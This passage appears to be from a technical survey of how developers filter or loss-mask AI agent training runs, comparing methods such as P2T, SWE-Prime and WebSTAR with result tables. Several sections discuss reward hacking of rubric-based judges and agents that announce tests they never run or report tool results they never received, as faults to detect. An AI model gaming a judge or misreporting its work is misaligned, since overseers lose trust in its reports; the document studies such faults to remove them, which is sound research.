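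Ranking could have changed the mix of tasks in the same way. About 9,000 of the runs came from WildClawBench, and some ClawTrack tasks were adapted from that benchmark. If those runs scored well on process, the top-ranked set would resemble the test more closely than the random set would. Choosing the same number of runs from each teacher and each source would remove both problems.

Using the same judge to train and evaluate a model can have more extreme effects in reinforcement learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on rubric scores for medical consultations. Its answers covered five points more of the rubric, but their appropriateness fell by 28 points. A judge from the same family as the training judge also detected harm, but less than an outside judge did. Filtering is probably safer because it uses the judge only once, on runs by other models, so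 the model being trained cannot search for outputs that the judge rewards.

This kind of inflation is fairly easy to check for. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has two judges from different families grade the same responses throughout training and treats diverging scores as a warning sign. A judge that is always too generous doesn't trigger a false alarm, because a constant bias can't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is.

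A second judge can change the conclusion. In *Autorubric* (2026), the number of perfect scores on 81 prompts rose from 21 to 30 under the judge that had guided the training, but only from 25 to 26 under an independent judge. The second judge graded fresh responses, so some of the difference may be chance. Wu and colleagues' comparison of four judges is reassuring because it shows that they rank runs similarly, but grading the trained students with one of the other three judges would be a more direct check.

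Hidden tests avoid the problem of having the same model choose the training runs and grade the student. Li and colleagues used them to compare a student trained on the runs GPT-4o rated highest with one trained on random runs. The student trained on the highest-rated runs did better, but only by about 1.3 standard errors.

### A small gain on web tasks

Ou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the examples in NNetNav-Live, a collection of web-browsing runs. It scored them on how well the agent explored and backtracked, divided up the task, read pages and checked its work, and on how clear the task was. The researchers trained one Llama-3.1-8B model on all 46,000 examples and another on the 6,000 with the highest scores. On WebArena, the first model completed 7.8% of the tasks and the second 8.7%, a difference of 0.98 points before rounding.

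That difference is eight tasks out of 812, or about 0.7 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Ou and colleagues also didn't train a student on 6,000 random examples, so even a real gain wouldn't show that the ranking helped. A random set of that size might have worked just as well. In the experiment by Zeng, Shi and colleagues, a student trained on 4,000 random coding runs did about as well as one trained on all 16,000.

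Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who made the dataset, trained the same model on the live-website runs without the judge. Their paper, *NNetNav*, reported 9.5% on WebArena, higher than both of the later students. Details of training and testing evidently matter at least as much here as the filter. Training on runs from WebArena's own websites instead raised the score to 16.3%.

The judge may also have helped by removing vague tasks, which is sensible but different from removing poor behaviour. NNetNav agents explore a website first, and a model then writes a task description to fit what they did, which can leave the goal vague. In one task, the agent must find a text-analysis model and "navigate through its related models or academic papers", with no clear stopping point. In a batch that Ou and colleagues examined, around half of the descriptions got one of the two lowest scores for clarity.

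It also isn't clear that the judge ranked whole runs. Murty and colleagues collected 5,577 live-website runs and split each into several training examples, so the 46,000 examples are probably individual steps with their histories. The experiment shows that a small subset can do about as well as the full set, but it provides very little evidence about filtering by process.

### Building runs from a reference patch

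*From Patches to Trajectories* describes P2T, a method that judges each step of a new run while building it. Each task in the source collection comes with the patch that the project's developers wrote, and P2T bases its judgments on what the patch implies an agent must discover before it can write a similar one. An outcome filter ignores this information.

One example is a bug in Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function for listing security rules ignored the user's filter and returned every rule because it looked for a parameter named exactly `Filter`, which never matched anything. The developers fixed it by changing one line to call a helper that the neighbouring functions already used.

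P2T starts by building a process graph. A model given the patch works backwards from it to propose the facts an agent would need to learn and the milestones it would need to reach, each with an action that would reveal it. A second model removes any that give the answer away. For Moto, the first model proposed "the fix is to call the helper at line 197", and the second rejected it because an agent could get this only from the patch. The second model kept the fact that a neighbouring function uses the helper, which an agent can learn by reading the file. The final graph had ten facts and six milestones, such as reproducing the bug and planning the fix, and recorded which had to come before others.

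A teacher that can't see the patch or the graph then works on the task in windows of ten steps. For each window, P2T samples two continuations. Another model, the curator, may rewrite one step in each to point the teacher toward a fact it can now find. The teacher continues from the rewritten step by itself, so each window has up to four candidates.

P2T scores the progress of each step *t* as

progress*ₜ* = (facts and milestones newly established) / (facts and milestones within reach just before the step)

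and gives 0 to a step that establishes anything before its prerequisites. A candidate's effectiveness is the sum over its steps. If the curator rewrote a step, that step must also be grounded, or the whole candidate scores 0. A program checks that the step mentions only files and functions that have already appeared, and a judge without the patch checks that its claims follow from what the agent has seen.

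In one window of the Moto run, the teacher produced a step with an empty thought, and the curator replaced it with a check of how the neighbouring function handles filters. The check established one of the four facts within reach. The teacher then found one of five facts and, later, one of four, for a total of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.70.

| Candidate | Effectiveness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First continuation, unchanged | 0.25 | 4,700 |
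| First continuation, one step rewritten | 0.70 | 4,300 |
| Second continuation, unchanged | 0.58 | 8,700 |
| Second continuation, one step rewritten | 0.70 | 5,400 |

P2T sets a minimum effectiveness, about 0.5 in this window, and selects the shortest candidate above it. Without this minimum, it would often select a candidate that skipped the investigation. If no candidate reaches the minimum, P2T selects the most effective one. It keeps only the first few steps of the selected candidate and repeats the procedure from there.

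P2T applies the tests last, when the agent submits its patch, and discards the run if the patch fails them. The Moto run ended with the one-line fix, but without the curator, the teacher went on to change a different part of the library for about 100 steps and broke an existing test.

### Better runs or more tasks

The researchers compared P2T with ordinary outcome filtering, using two teachers and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder as students. They also trained students on a random subset of the P2T runs that was the same size as the outcome-filtered set. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified.

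| Student | Teacher | Outcome filter | P2T, equal number of runs | P2T, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32B | GLM-5 | 38.4% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14B | GLM-5 | 34.8% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

The full P2T set raised the resolve rate by 7.2 to 10.8 points, a large gain compared with most results in this field. The paper attributes the gain to the quality of the runs rather than the amount of data, because P2T also beat the outcome filter when the sets were the same size. But at equal size the average gain was only 1.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the full sets, so about four fifths of the improvement appeared only when the students had more runs.

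Most of the extra runs come from tasks that the teacher couldn't solve alone. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher, the outcome filter left about 30% of 2,126 tasks, or roughly 630, while P2T produced about 1,800 runs. This fits the earlier evidence that losing hard tasks is one of the main drawbacks of an outcome filter. The equal-sized subsets also include some of these harder tasks, so even the 1.8 points may not come entirely from a cleaner process. Comparing both kinds of run on the same tasks would separate the effect of a cleaner process from the effect of harder tasks.

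P2T takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers tested whether using that time for more attempts would work better. They ran the teacher four times on every task and kept the shortest passing run for each. This took about 272 GPU-hours, compared with 226 for P2T, and the 32B student trained on these runs reached 43.2%, 7.2 points below full P2T.

Keeping the shortest passing run looks promising as a simple process filter. It did about as well as the equal-sized P2T set (42.4%) and needs no judge, graph or reference patch. Part of its 3.6-point gain over a single attempt per task may come from extra tasks, since four attempts raised the share of tasks with a passing run from about 29% to 34.3%. Training a student on a random passing run for each of those tasks would show how much choosing the shortest run contributed.

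The researchers also removed parts of P2T one at a time. When they chose a random candidate above the floor instead of the shortest, the average run grew from 72.5 to 77.8 steps and the 32B student's resolve rate fell from 50.4% to 48.8%, a drop well within the noise. Removing the groundedness check lowered the 32B student's rate much more, to 43.2%, and lowered the 14B student's rate by 8.2 points, to slightly below its rate with the outcome filter.

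This is strong evidence that training on steps the earlier text doesn't justify harms student models. A student can't learn how to find a file from an agent that opens exactly the right one for no visible reason, even if the run looks efficient. The experiment is less informative about ordinary runs, because the check applies only to steps that the curator rewrote with hints from the graph. A teacher without those hints can also take unjustified steps, but it has no hidden knowledge of the answer to leak.

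Even grounded steps may contain some hindsight. The Moto curator had good grounds for everything it wrote about the neighbouring function, but it looked there because the graph listed that fact. A student may learn a useful habit from this, such as checking how similar code works, or it may learn to act on guesses that were right only because the curator had the graph.

### What a judge adds, and where it errs

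The clearest reason to use a judge is to catch unsupported claims. In the altered `page_count` run, where the agent announces a test but submits without running it, a careless judge might accept the announcement as proof that the test ran. The filtering prompt in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) tells the judge that reasoning is not evidence of execution. The judge must read the whole run and compare the agent's reasoning with its commands and their results.

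A judge can also recognise work toward the wrong goal. A rule can miss such work because every call in a long detour may be new, succeed and match the thought before it. In the ClawTrack attempt that reached the answer after many irrelevant searches, the judge repeatedly scored goal alignment at 0.3. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) gives its judge nine requirements for each run, including relevance, information flow and the grounding of tool parameters, and asks for a single yes-or-no verdict.

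Judges can be inconsistent, however. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports one that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Averaging scores over many turns, as ClawTrack does, cancels some of this noise, but a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole run does not. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports better agreement between two different judges, which made the same decision on 91 of 100 runs. Its main judge kept 65% of all runs, and two judges that each kept 65% at random would still agree about 55% of the time.

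Other errors are systematic, and averaging won't remove them. *Metric Match* (2026) lists three known biases in which judges can favour an answer for its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. Position matters mainly when a judge compares two runs side by side, so scoring each run separately avoids most of this bias. The length and style biases remain, and a student trained on the filtered runs would learn them as habits.

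*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that successive releases of the MiniMax model did not reliably improve as judges, and that a different model was best on each of three test sets. A developer therefore needs to check the judge against human readers on the kind of runs it will filter, and again after changing models.

The hardest choice is whether to show the judge the answer, since doing so risks the hindsight bias described earlier. ClawTrack's rubrics draw on the reference solution, while the terminal-data prompt forbids the judge to consult the task's hidden checks. A judge without the answer is less likely to penalize reasonable exploration but is easier to mislead.

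P2T uses models with access to the patch to decide which discoveries matter, and a judge without access to check whether each rewritten step makes sense given what the agent had seen. A filter for finished runs could divide the work the same way. The researchers found that, when teachers worked without help, runs that covered more of the graph were more likely to pass, with a correlation of about 0.36. That correlation includes both passing and failing runs, so it doesn't show whether coverage can identify the better of two passing runs.

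## Training experiments that mask faulty steps and keep the run

Filtering whole runs leaves faulty steps in the runs it keeps and discards any useful steps in the runs it drops. Loss masking avoids both problems by excluding only the faulty steps from the training loss. The experiments differ mainly in how researchers decide which steps to mask.

### The masked objective

Each step *t* gets a weight *m*ₜ, which is 1 if the student should learn to produce the step and 0 if it should only read it. Training then minimises

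L(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ over runs Σₜ *m*ₜ Σⱼ log π_θ(*a*ₜ,ⱼ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ,₁ … *a*ₜ,ⱼ₋₁)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the steps with weight 1. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary fine-tuning objective, averaged over tokens. Setting *m*ₜ to 0 removes step *t* from the sum but not from the later histories *h*ₜ₊₁, *h*ₜ₊₂ and so on, so the student still reads the step when it predicts what comes next. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which describes the training of an agent for physics problems, distinguishes this loss mask from an attention mask, which controls what the model can read.

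Suppose an agent tries a wrong repair to `page_count` before finding the right one, and a developer masks the wrong repair.

| Step | Thought and action | Observation | *m*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Let me read the function." Open `paging.py` | the whole file | 1 |
| 2 | "The result is one page short, so add one." Change the line to `return items // per_page + 1` | file saved | 0 |
| 3 | "Run the tests." Run `pytest` | 1 failed: `page_count(9, 3)` returned 4, expected 3 | 1 |
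| 4 | "Adding one is wrong when the items divide evenly. Round up instead." Change the line to `return -(-items // per_page)` | file saved | 1 |
| 5 | "Run the tests again." Run `pytest` | 14 passed | 1 |

The student trains on the thoughts and actions of steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. The observations stay in its context but are left out of the loss, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the thought and action of step 2 are treated the same way.

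Training on step 4 raises π(*a*₄ | *h*₄), the probability of the right repair after a wrong edit and a failed test. Training on step 2 would raise π(*a*₂ | *h*₂), the probability of making the wrong edit after reading the file. These are separate conditional probabilities, so the student can learn to recover without learning to make the mistake. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) uses this to train an agent that answers questions about long videos by zooming in on parts of them. The training runs include deliberate zooms into the wrong part. The mask covers those steps, and the student trains on zooming back out and moving to the right part.

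A developer could instead cut the run off at step 2, but then the student would never see the correction. Deleting only step 2 would leave the agent correcting an edit it never made. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a JetBrains paper, uses masking partly because it doesn't create this kind of artificial situation.

Averaging the loss within each run first, as *TriPhysBench* does, gives each remaining token more weight when more of its run is masked. If a developer masked 80% of a run's tokens, each remaining token would count five times as much as a token in an unmasked run of the same length. The few unmasked steps in the worst runs would therefore get extra weight.

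### SWE-Prime's two stages

Zheng and colleagues filtered whole runs, then masked low-scoring segments in the ones they kept. They first applied the five rule-based scores described earlier to 32,161 passing runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B and kept the best tenth. A language model then scored the segments of each of these runs, and the student trained only on segments that scored at least 7 out of 10.

Many runs are too long for the scoring model to read at once, so it reads them in windows. A window can end in the middle of a segment, before the agent's purpose is clear. The model therefore carries the last segment of each window into the next and judges it again with the steps that follow. The model also gets a short summary of the task, the facts established so far and any risks.

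Zheng and colleagues trained three student models of about 30 billion parameters each. The table shows their resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified and the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro.

| Training data | Qwen3-30B, Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | Qwen3-30B, Pro | GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 40.4 | 44.8 | 8.2 | 11.2 | 29.6 |
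| All passing runs | 36.8 | 41.4 | 51.0 | 16.8 | 24.6 | 31.1 |
| Random tenth | 26.6 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 27.2 |
| Stage one only | 34.6 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 23.0 | 30.9 |
| Both stages | 39.6 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 18.9 | 27.0 | 34.8 |

The first stage alone did about as well as training on all the passing runs, using a tenth of the data. It also beat a random tenth in all six comparisons, by 3.7 to 12.2 points. This advantage is larger than the 2.8 points from ranking by TQS, perhaps because SWE-Prime also selects from different kinds of issue and allows runs up to four times as long.

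Surprisingly, the student trained on the random tenth did worse than the untrained model in four of the six comparisons. One possible reason is that a tenth of the data, with the same training settings, gives about a tenth as many updates, which may have only partly changed the student's behavior. This applies equally to the first-stage runs, so it doesn't explain why they did better.

The last two rows show the effect of the mask itself, because both students trained on the same runs. Masking raised the resolve rate by 5.0, 7.8 and 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.8, 4.0 and 3.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. These gains are 0.9 to 2.5 times their standard errors, calculated as for the TQS students. All six are positive, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, although the three students share the same runs and masks and so aren't independent tests.

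### Settings tuned on a test benchmark

Zheng and colleagues chose the two main settings, the share of runs to keep and the minimum segment score, by training Qwen3-Coder-30B with different values and testing it on SWE-bench Verified, where they also reported results. That student's score of 53.2% is therefore the best of several attempts at the same 500 tasks, and probably overstates how well the method works. This problem affects the SWE-Bench Pro results much less, and masking helped all three students there too.

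The tuning results also suggest how noisy the scores are.

| Segments trained on | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| All (no mask) | 50.2% |
| Score of 5 or more | 46.8% |
| Score of 7 or more | 53.2% |
| Score of 8 or more | 49.6% |
| Score of 9 or more | 47.0% |

Masking only the worst segments, with a cutoff of 5, lowered the score by 3.4 points. Masking the mediocre ones as well, with a cutoff of 7, raised it by 6.4 from there, for a net gain of 3 points. It is hard to explain why masking the worst segments would hurt but masking more would help. If the drop is due to chance, the net gain could be too.

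Two more students would have made the experiment more informative. One would train on the same runs with randomly chosen segments masked, to test whether the judge's choices matter. The other would train on all 32,161 runs with masks, to test whether masking makes the first stage unnecessary, though scoring that many runs with a language model would cost about ten times as much.

### How the trained students behaved

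The next table gives the average number of turns per attempt. Each attempt could last up to 100 turns.

| Training data | Qwen3-30B, Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | Qwen3-30B, Pro | GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 68.3 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| All passing runs | 65.2 | 67.9 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 79.7 | 83.6 |
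| Stage one only | 64.7 | 61.7 | 74.2 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| Both stages | 61.1 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 62.2 | 70.8 | 70.9 |

Training on all the passing runs made the student models' attempts longer in every case except GLM-4.7-Flash on SWE-bench Verified. Longer attempts aren't necessarily worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, GLM-4.7-Flash went from 36 turns to 80 while its resolve rate more than doubled, so the untrained model was probably stopping too early.

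Some of the extra turns were waste, though, because the SWE-Prime students solved more tasks than the students trained on everything while taking 4.1 to 12.7 fewer turns. About 60% of that reduction came when Zheng and colleagues added the mask, and the rest came from the first stage.

The students also showed more of the behavior that the method selects for. Compared with training on all the passing runs, SWE-Prime lowered Zheng and colleagues' measure of redundancy by up to 0.188 and raised the tool success rate by up to 0.094. The share of attempts in which the agent looked at the code before editing it rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. These measures closely resemble the rules of the first stage, and the comparison leaves out students trained on that stage alone, so it can't show whether the mask itself reduced repetition.

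### Masking the harmful steps of failed runs

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* applies masks mainly to failed runs. The JetBrains researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs from a public collection. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4, read each failed run once, without being told that it had failed, and labelled every step. The researchers masked the steps it labelled harmful.

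They tested each student seven times on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the share of tasks that a student solved at least once.

| Training data | Average resolve rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | – |
| Failed runs | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed runs, masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Passing and failed runs | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Passing runs | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Passing runs, and failed runs masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
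| Passing and failed runs, both masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Adding masked failed runs to the passing ones raised the resolve rate by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The larger set has twice as many runs, so part of the gain could come from more data. The gain is only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points between students trained on the same data with different random seeds. The share of tasks solved at least once didn't change, so the student seems to have become more consistent on tasks it could already solve rather than learning to solve new ones.

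Masking made a bigger difference in comparisons that used the same runs with and without it. With all 10,000 runs, masking the faulty steps in the failed ones raised the score by 3.7 points, from 28.5% to 32.2%. With only the 5,000 failed runs, the gain was 1.1 points before rounding, based on five training runs. Masking should matter less when half the runs are unmasked, so the 3.7-point gain is probably partly luck.

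The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. In the training data, it flagged 7.1% of the steps in failed runs. If it was equally accurate there, about 15% of those steps were harmful, and the student still trained on most of them, or about 11% of all steps in failed runs. A better critic could therefore help considerably more.

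The last row is the most relevant to a developer who wants to clean up passing runs. The critic flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs, yet masking those steps lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. Since passing runs contain fewer harmful steps, a larger share of the flags are probably false alarms. The critic's instructions may add to these false alarms. They are to imagine the shortest correct path and treat opening "irrelevant files" as harmful, but an agent often has to read a file to find out that it is irrelevant.

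SWE-Prime successfully masked faulty parts of passing runs, but its judge had the reference patch, scored whole segments and was told to consider what the agent knew at the time. Any of these could explain the difference.

This method also does little about loops and redundant calls. The critic uses the label "unnecessary" for repeated actions and redundant exploration, and the student still trains on steps with that label. Masking them wouldn't have worked well, because the critic found only 22% of the unnecessary steps, and only a quarter of the steps it labeled unnecessary actually were.

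### The same examples with and without a mask

*ROSS* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison on passing examples. It retrains the final version of a model on successful answers that the model gave earlier in training. A reviewer model, GLM-5.2, marks the parts worth learning. In one example, the model calculates what percentage 250,000 is of 20,000, considers 8%, and checks several times before settling on 1,250%. An outcome filter would keep all of this reasoning.

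The average scores below are for students trained on identical examples, with and without the mask.

| Earlier training | Before retraining | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tests) | 75.2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Programming (2 tests) | 42.1 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics, programming and instructions (6 tests) | 58.4 | 58.5 | 62.2 |

In the last row, the mask provided nearly all of the gain. That test used single answers without tools, so the result may not carry over to agents. The same method raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.2% to 68.4%, but the baseline was the model before retraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

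### Masks based on error messages

A program can find some faulty steps without a judge. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the tool outputs for error messages and masked the step that caused each one. In one example, an agent asked to see lines 345 to 381 of a file with 380 lines. They did not mask steps whose errors came from reproducing the bug or running tests, since a failing test at that point is useful information and often the intended result.

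Masking raised the resolve rate from 40.2% to 42.2% for the 8-billion-parameter student and from 50.4% to 52.6% for the 32-billion-parameter student. Both students also trained on short runs before long ones. Without that ordering, masking raised the scores by 2.4 and 3.0 points. Each gain amounts to only 10 to 15 tasks, but the four gains are similar, so a small real effect is fairly likely, and the mask takes almost no compute.

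However, it would miss all three faults in the altered `page_count` runs. Reopening a file, printing lines the agent has already read and submitting without running the announced test all succeed, so none produces an error message.

### Grading every click

Masking has produced its largest gains in agents that operate websites. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) had an OpenAI computer-use model attempt 1,326 tasks 16 times each and kept about 13,300 runs that GPT-4o judged successful. Another model, o4-mini, then graded each step from 0 to 10. It proposed three alternative actions and lowered the grade if any was clearly better. The student trained only on steps graded above 5, with the other steps left as context.

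Fewer than half of the steps in the successful runs met that standard. A 7-billion-parameter student completed 29.9% of the test tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, when trained on all 97,000 steps, and 39.6% when trained on only the 46,000 good ones. For the 32-billion-parameter student, masking raised the scores on two other benchmarks from 14.5% to 20.4% and from 14.5% to 23.8%.

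He and colleagues also compared different minimum grades while holding the number of trained steps at 100,000, so quantity can't explain the differences in score. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 29.7% with a minimum of 2, and between 40.2% and 43.3% with minimums of 4, 5, 6 and 8. Excluding the clearly bad steps seems to matter a great deal, while the exact minimum beyond that seems to matter very little.

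Masking probably helps more here than in coding because the teacher made many more mistakes. When over half of the steps are wrong or wasteful, masking them changes most of what the student imitates. The JetBrains critic, by contrast, flagged one in 25 steps in passing runs.

The grading doesn't require a large model. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter grader to reproduce o4-mini's scores and used both graders on a new set of runs. The larger student scored 45.7% on WebVoyager with the small grader and 45.4% with o4-mini, compared with 33.4% without masking. The smaller student scored 3 points lower with the small grader than with o4-mini, but still 8.4 points higher than without masking.

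### Training on recoveries from the student's own mistakes

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, built training trajectories around mistakes made by an early version of the student model. They first trained Llama-2-7B on half of their expert trajectories, then had it attempt the remaining tasks while a stronger model monitored it. When the smaller model made a mistake, the stronger one wrote a first-person reflection and a corrected action, and the trajectory continued from there.

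In one run, the agent has to buy a beige bath brush but selects green. In the next step, it notes that green doesn't match the request and selects beige. The student trains on that correction but not on the choice of green, which is masked.

Adding 708 of these runs to the expert ones raised the average reward over five test sets from 0.624 to 0.672. Without the mask, the average was 0.665, so most of the gain came from the recoveries and only 0.007 from masking the mistakes. Masking raised the score on new science tasks from 0.576 to 0.660 but lowered it on familiar household tasks from 0.816 to 0.716. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that the household tasks tolerate wrong actions better, so a student loses little by exploring more.

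In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents that analyse satellite images. They argue that a small model trained only on perfect runs fails when a real tool returns an error. Their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 65.9% on Earth-Bench, compared with 43.8% for an untrained model eight times its size. Their agent was also trained with reinforcement learning at a later stage, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

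### Replacing errors instead of masking them

A program can also rewrite the run so that the error no longer appears. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) did this in reinforcement learning, where training on a successful run makes all of its actions more probable, including any failed tool calls.

When the model writes Python code that fails to run, it gets up to three chances to correct it. If a correction works, a program scores the similarity of the failed and corrected code from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more suggests a small slip, so the program keeps the original reasoning and swaps in the corrected code. If the score is lower, it replaces the reasoning as well. Either way, the program removes the failed code and its error message from the history. Because the model wrote the correction after seeing the error, the trainer has to recalculate how probable that code is given the cleaned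 history.

With CLEANER, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 72.7% on AIME 2024 and from 59.4% to 67.1% on AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems. Those figures overstate what the model learned, because it also had the correction procedure during the test. Without the procedure, it scored 72.1% and 64.6%. The gain also depends on the training settings. At a lower learning rate, CLEANER reached 64.2% on AIME 2025 even with the correction procedure, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary method.

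Deleting errors from a run removes failed code and long error messages, which take up space and may mislead the model in later steps. However, the model then no longer practises recovering from errors. Xu, Chen and Li accepted this for their main model, but left 30% of the runs uncleaned when they trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that it would keep its ability to debug. A loss mask avoids this trade-off in supervised fine-tuning, although the failed code and error messages stay in the student's context.

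They also tried penalizing the failed calls directly, but this didn't improve results on complex tasks and eventually made training collapse. Chen, Singh and colleagues had much more success training a model to prefer leaving a loop over continuing it. This may be because a loop is visible in the action itself, while failed code often follows from a mistake in the reasoning before it.

### Faults that a mask leaves in place

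Masking a bad step, like dropping the whole run, removes an example the student could copy, but it doesn't train the student to avoid that step. That is enough when the fault is a quirk of the teacher, but not when the student already loops without having learned it from the teacher.

Masked steps stay in the student's context, so the student also learns to continue from them. Suppose the agent guesses the right file for no visible reason and a developer masks that step. The next steps, in which the agent reads and repairs the file, look sensible and stay in the loss, but they depend on finding the right file, which the student never learned to do.

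A mask also cannot supply a missing step. In the altered `page_count` run, the agent announces a test and then submits without running it. Masking that whole step stops the student from learning the mismatch, but nothing in the run shows an agent running the test it announced. Masking only the thought would be worse, because the student would learn to submit without running or mentioning a test. Fixing this run requires a new step, which a teacher could write or the agent could produce in another attempt.

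The most serious practical risk is that the judge masks useful exploration. He and colleagues compared o4-mini's grades with a person's on 100 steps, and the two agreed on 73. o4-mini rejected 16 of the 52 steps that the person accepted. They disagreed mainly because o4-mini was harsher on exploratory steps that weren't wrong. If a judge makes that mistake consistently, the student mostly practices acting, with little practice at looking around first. The earlier experiment with terminal agents suggests that this would do real harm, since masking the teacher's targeted observations did.

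## What model developers report doing

Many of the agent-training recipes that developers published in 2025 and 2026 include some kind of process check. These recipes show which faults developers consider worth removing, but they are much weaker evidence that removing those faults helps, because developers usually compare the finished model only with an untrained one or with rival models.

The recipes may also be unrepresentative, because several describe research projects at Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent rather than those companies' main models. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, call the methods behind even the most prominent open models largely opaque. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model released with its data and code, says the same of filtering recipes and agent logs. The Nemotron-Terminal paper is a partial exception, since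 it compares filtered and unfiltered training sets.

### Loops

The AllSpark Team's *Iris* (2026) gives the most explicit loop rule. The team trained two web-search agents on a stronger teacher's runs. It kept only runs with a correct final answer, and removed those with repetition loops, runaway tool calling or reasoning that never reached an end. The main detector slides a window *w* along the text of the run, compresses it with the standard library zlib, and computes

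ρ(*w*) = length of *w* / length of *w* after compression

Repetitive text compresses far more than ordinary prose. Ordinary English might shrink to about half its length, while a window in which the agent writes the same sentence twenty times might shrink to less than a tenth. The team rejects a run if any window reaches a set compression ratio.

This test can catch an agent that alternates between several calls, which comparing neighbouring calls would miss. But it works best on long stretches of repeated text, and an agent that opens `paging.py` four times writes very little each time. The team therefore added other detectors, including one for consecutive tool calls with identical arguments, which is nearly the same as SWE-Prime's test. That test's false alarms on slow builds matter less here because these agents can only search and read pages.

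Peng and colleagues used a model judge to filter runs on command-line tasks. It removed runs in which the agent kept repeating exactly the same command, or made tiny syntax changes without changing its approach. An exact-match filter would miss the second kind. A tiny change is sometimes the right fix, though, so the judge has to avoid removing those runs.

Other recipes give the judge more discretion. In *VideoResearchAgent*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find evidence in online videos and had a judge check that each run avoided "redundant loops". *OneSearch-VL* (2026) describes a similar check for "ineffective repetition", applied only to runs with a correct answer. These criteria let a judge accept a useful repeat, but judges may disagree about which repeats are useful.

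### Too many tool calls, or too few

In *ReThinker*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) filtered the runs of an agent that answers expert-level science questions. They dropped runs with too few tool calls to resolve the question and runs with a very large number of calls that didn't help.

In *WebWatcher*, Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to research questions about images. They set only a minimum number of tool calls, dropping every run with fewer than three to discourage shortcuts. This rule does not filter out wasteful runs. It would allow a run that opens the same page three times but drop one that finds the answer in two good searches.

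The minimum still makes sense for research questions, because a strong teacher may already know or guess the answer, and a student with less knowledge can't copy that. To deal with waste, Geng and colleagues separately had GPT-4o review each step, and they dropped runs with invented content, contradictions or unjustified tool calls.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, instead filtered research runs by length. They kept runs of 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, reasoning that shorter ones usually come from tasks that are too easy. The upper limit is also the longest sequence they trained on.

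After each round of reinforcement learning, the AllSpark Team selected questions that the model had answered correctly in some attempts but no more than half. From the successful attempts that met a minimum number of tool calls, it kept the shortest for further fine-tuning. The minimum is meant to remove lucky or trivial solutions, and choosing the shortest run discourages needless searching. The method is similar to the shortest-passing-run baseline that did fairly well in the P2T experiments.

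### Words that don't match actions

Two of the recipes check for something close to intent mismatch. Tang and colleagues removed runs in which the model's internal reasoning contradicted its output. In *Iris*, a judge checks individual turns for faults such as reasoning inconsistent with the action taken.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked mainly at what the agent claims after it acts. Their judge rejects a run if the agent claims that a tool call succeeded when the call returned nothing useful, or reports search results that it never received. It also rejects runs in which the agent keeps a wrong belief after finding evidence against it.

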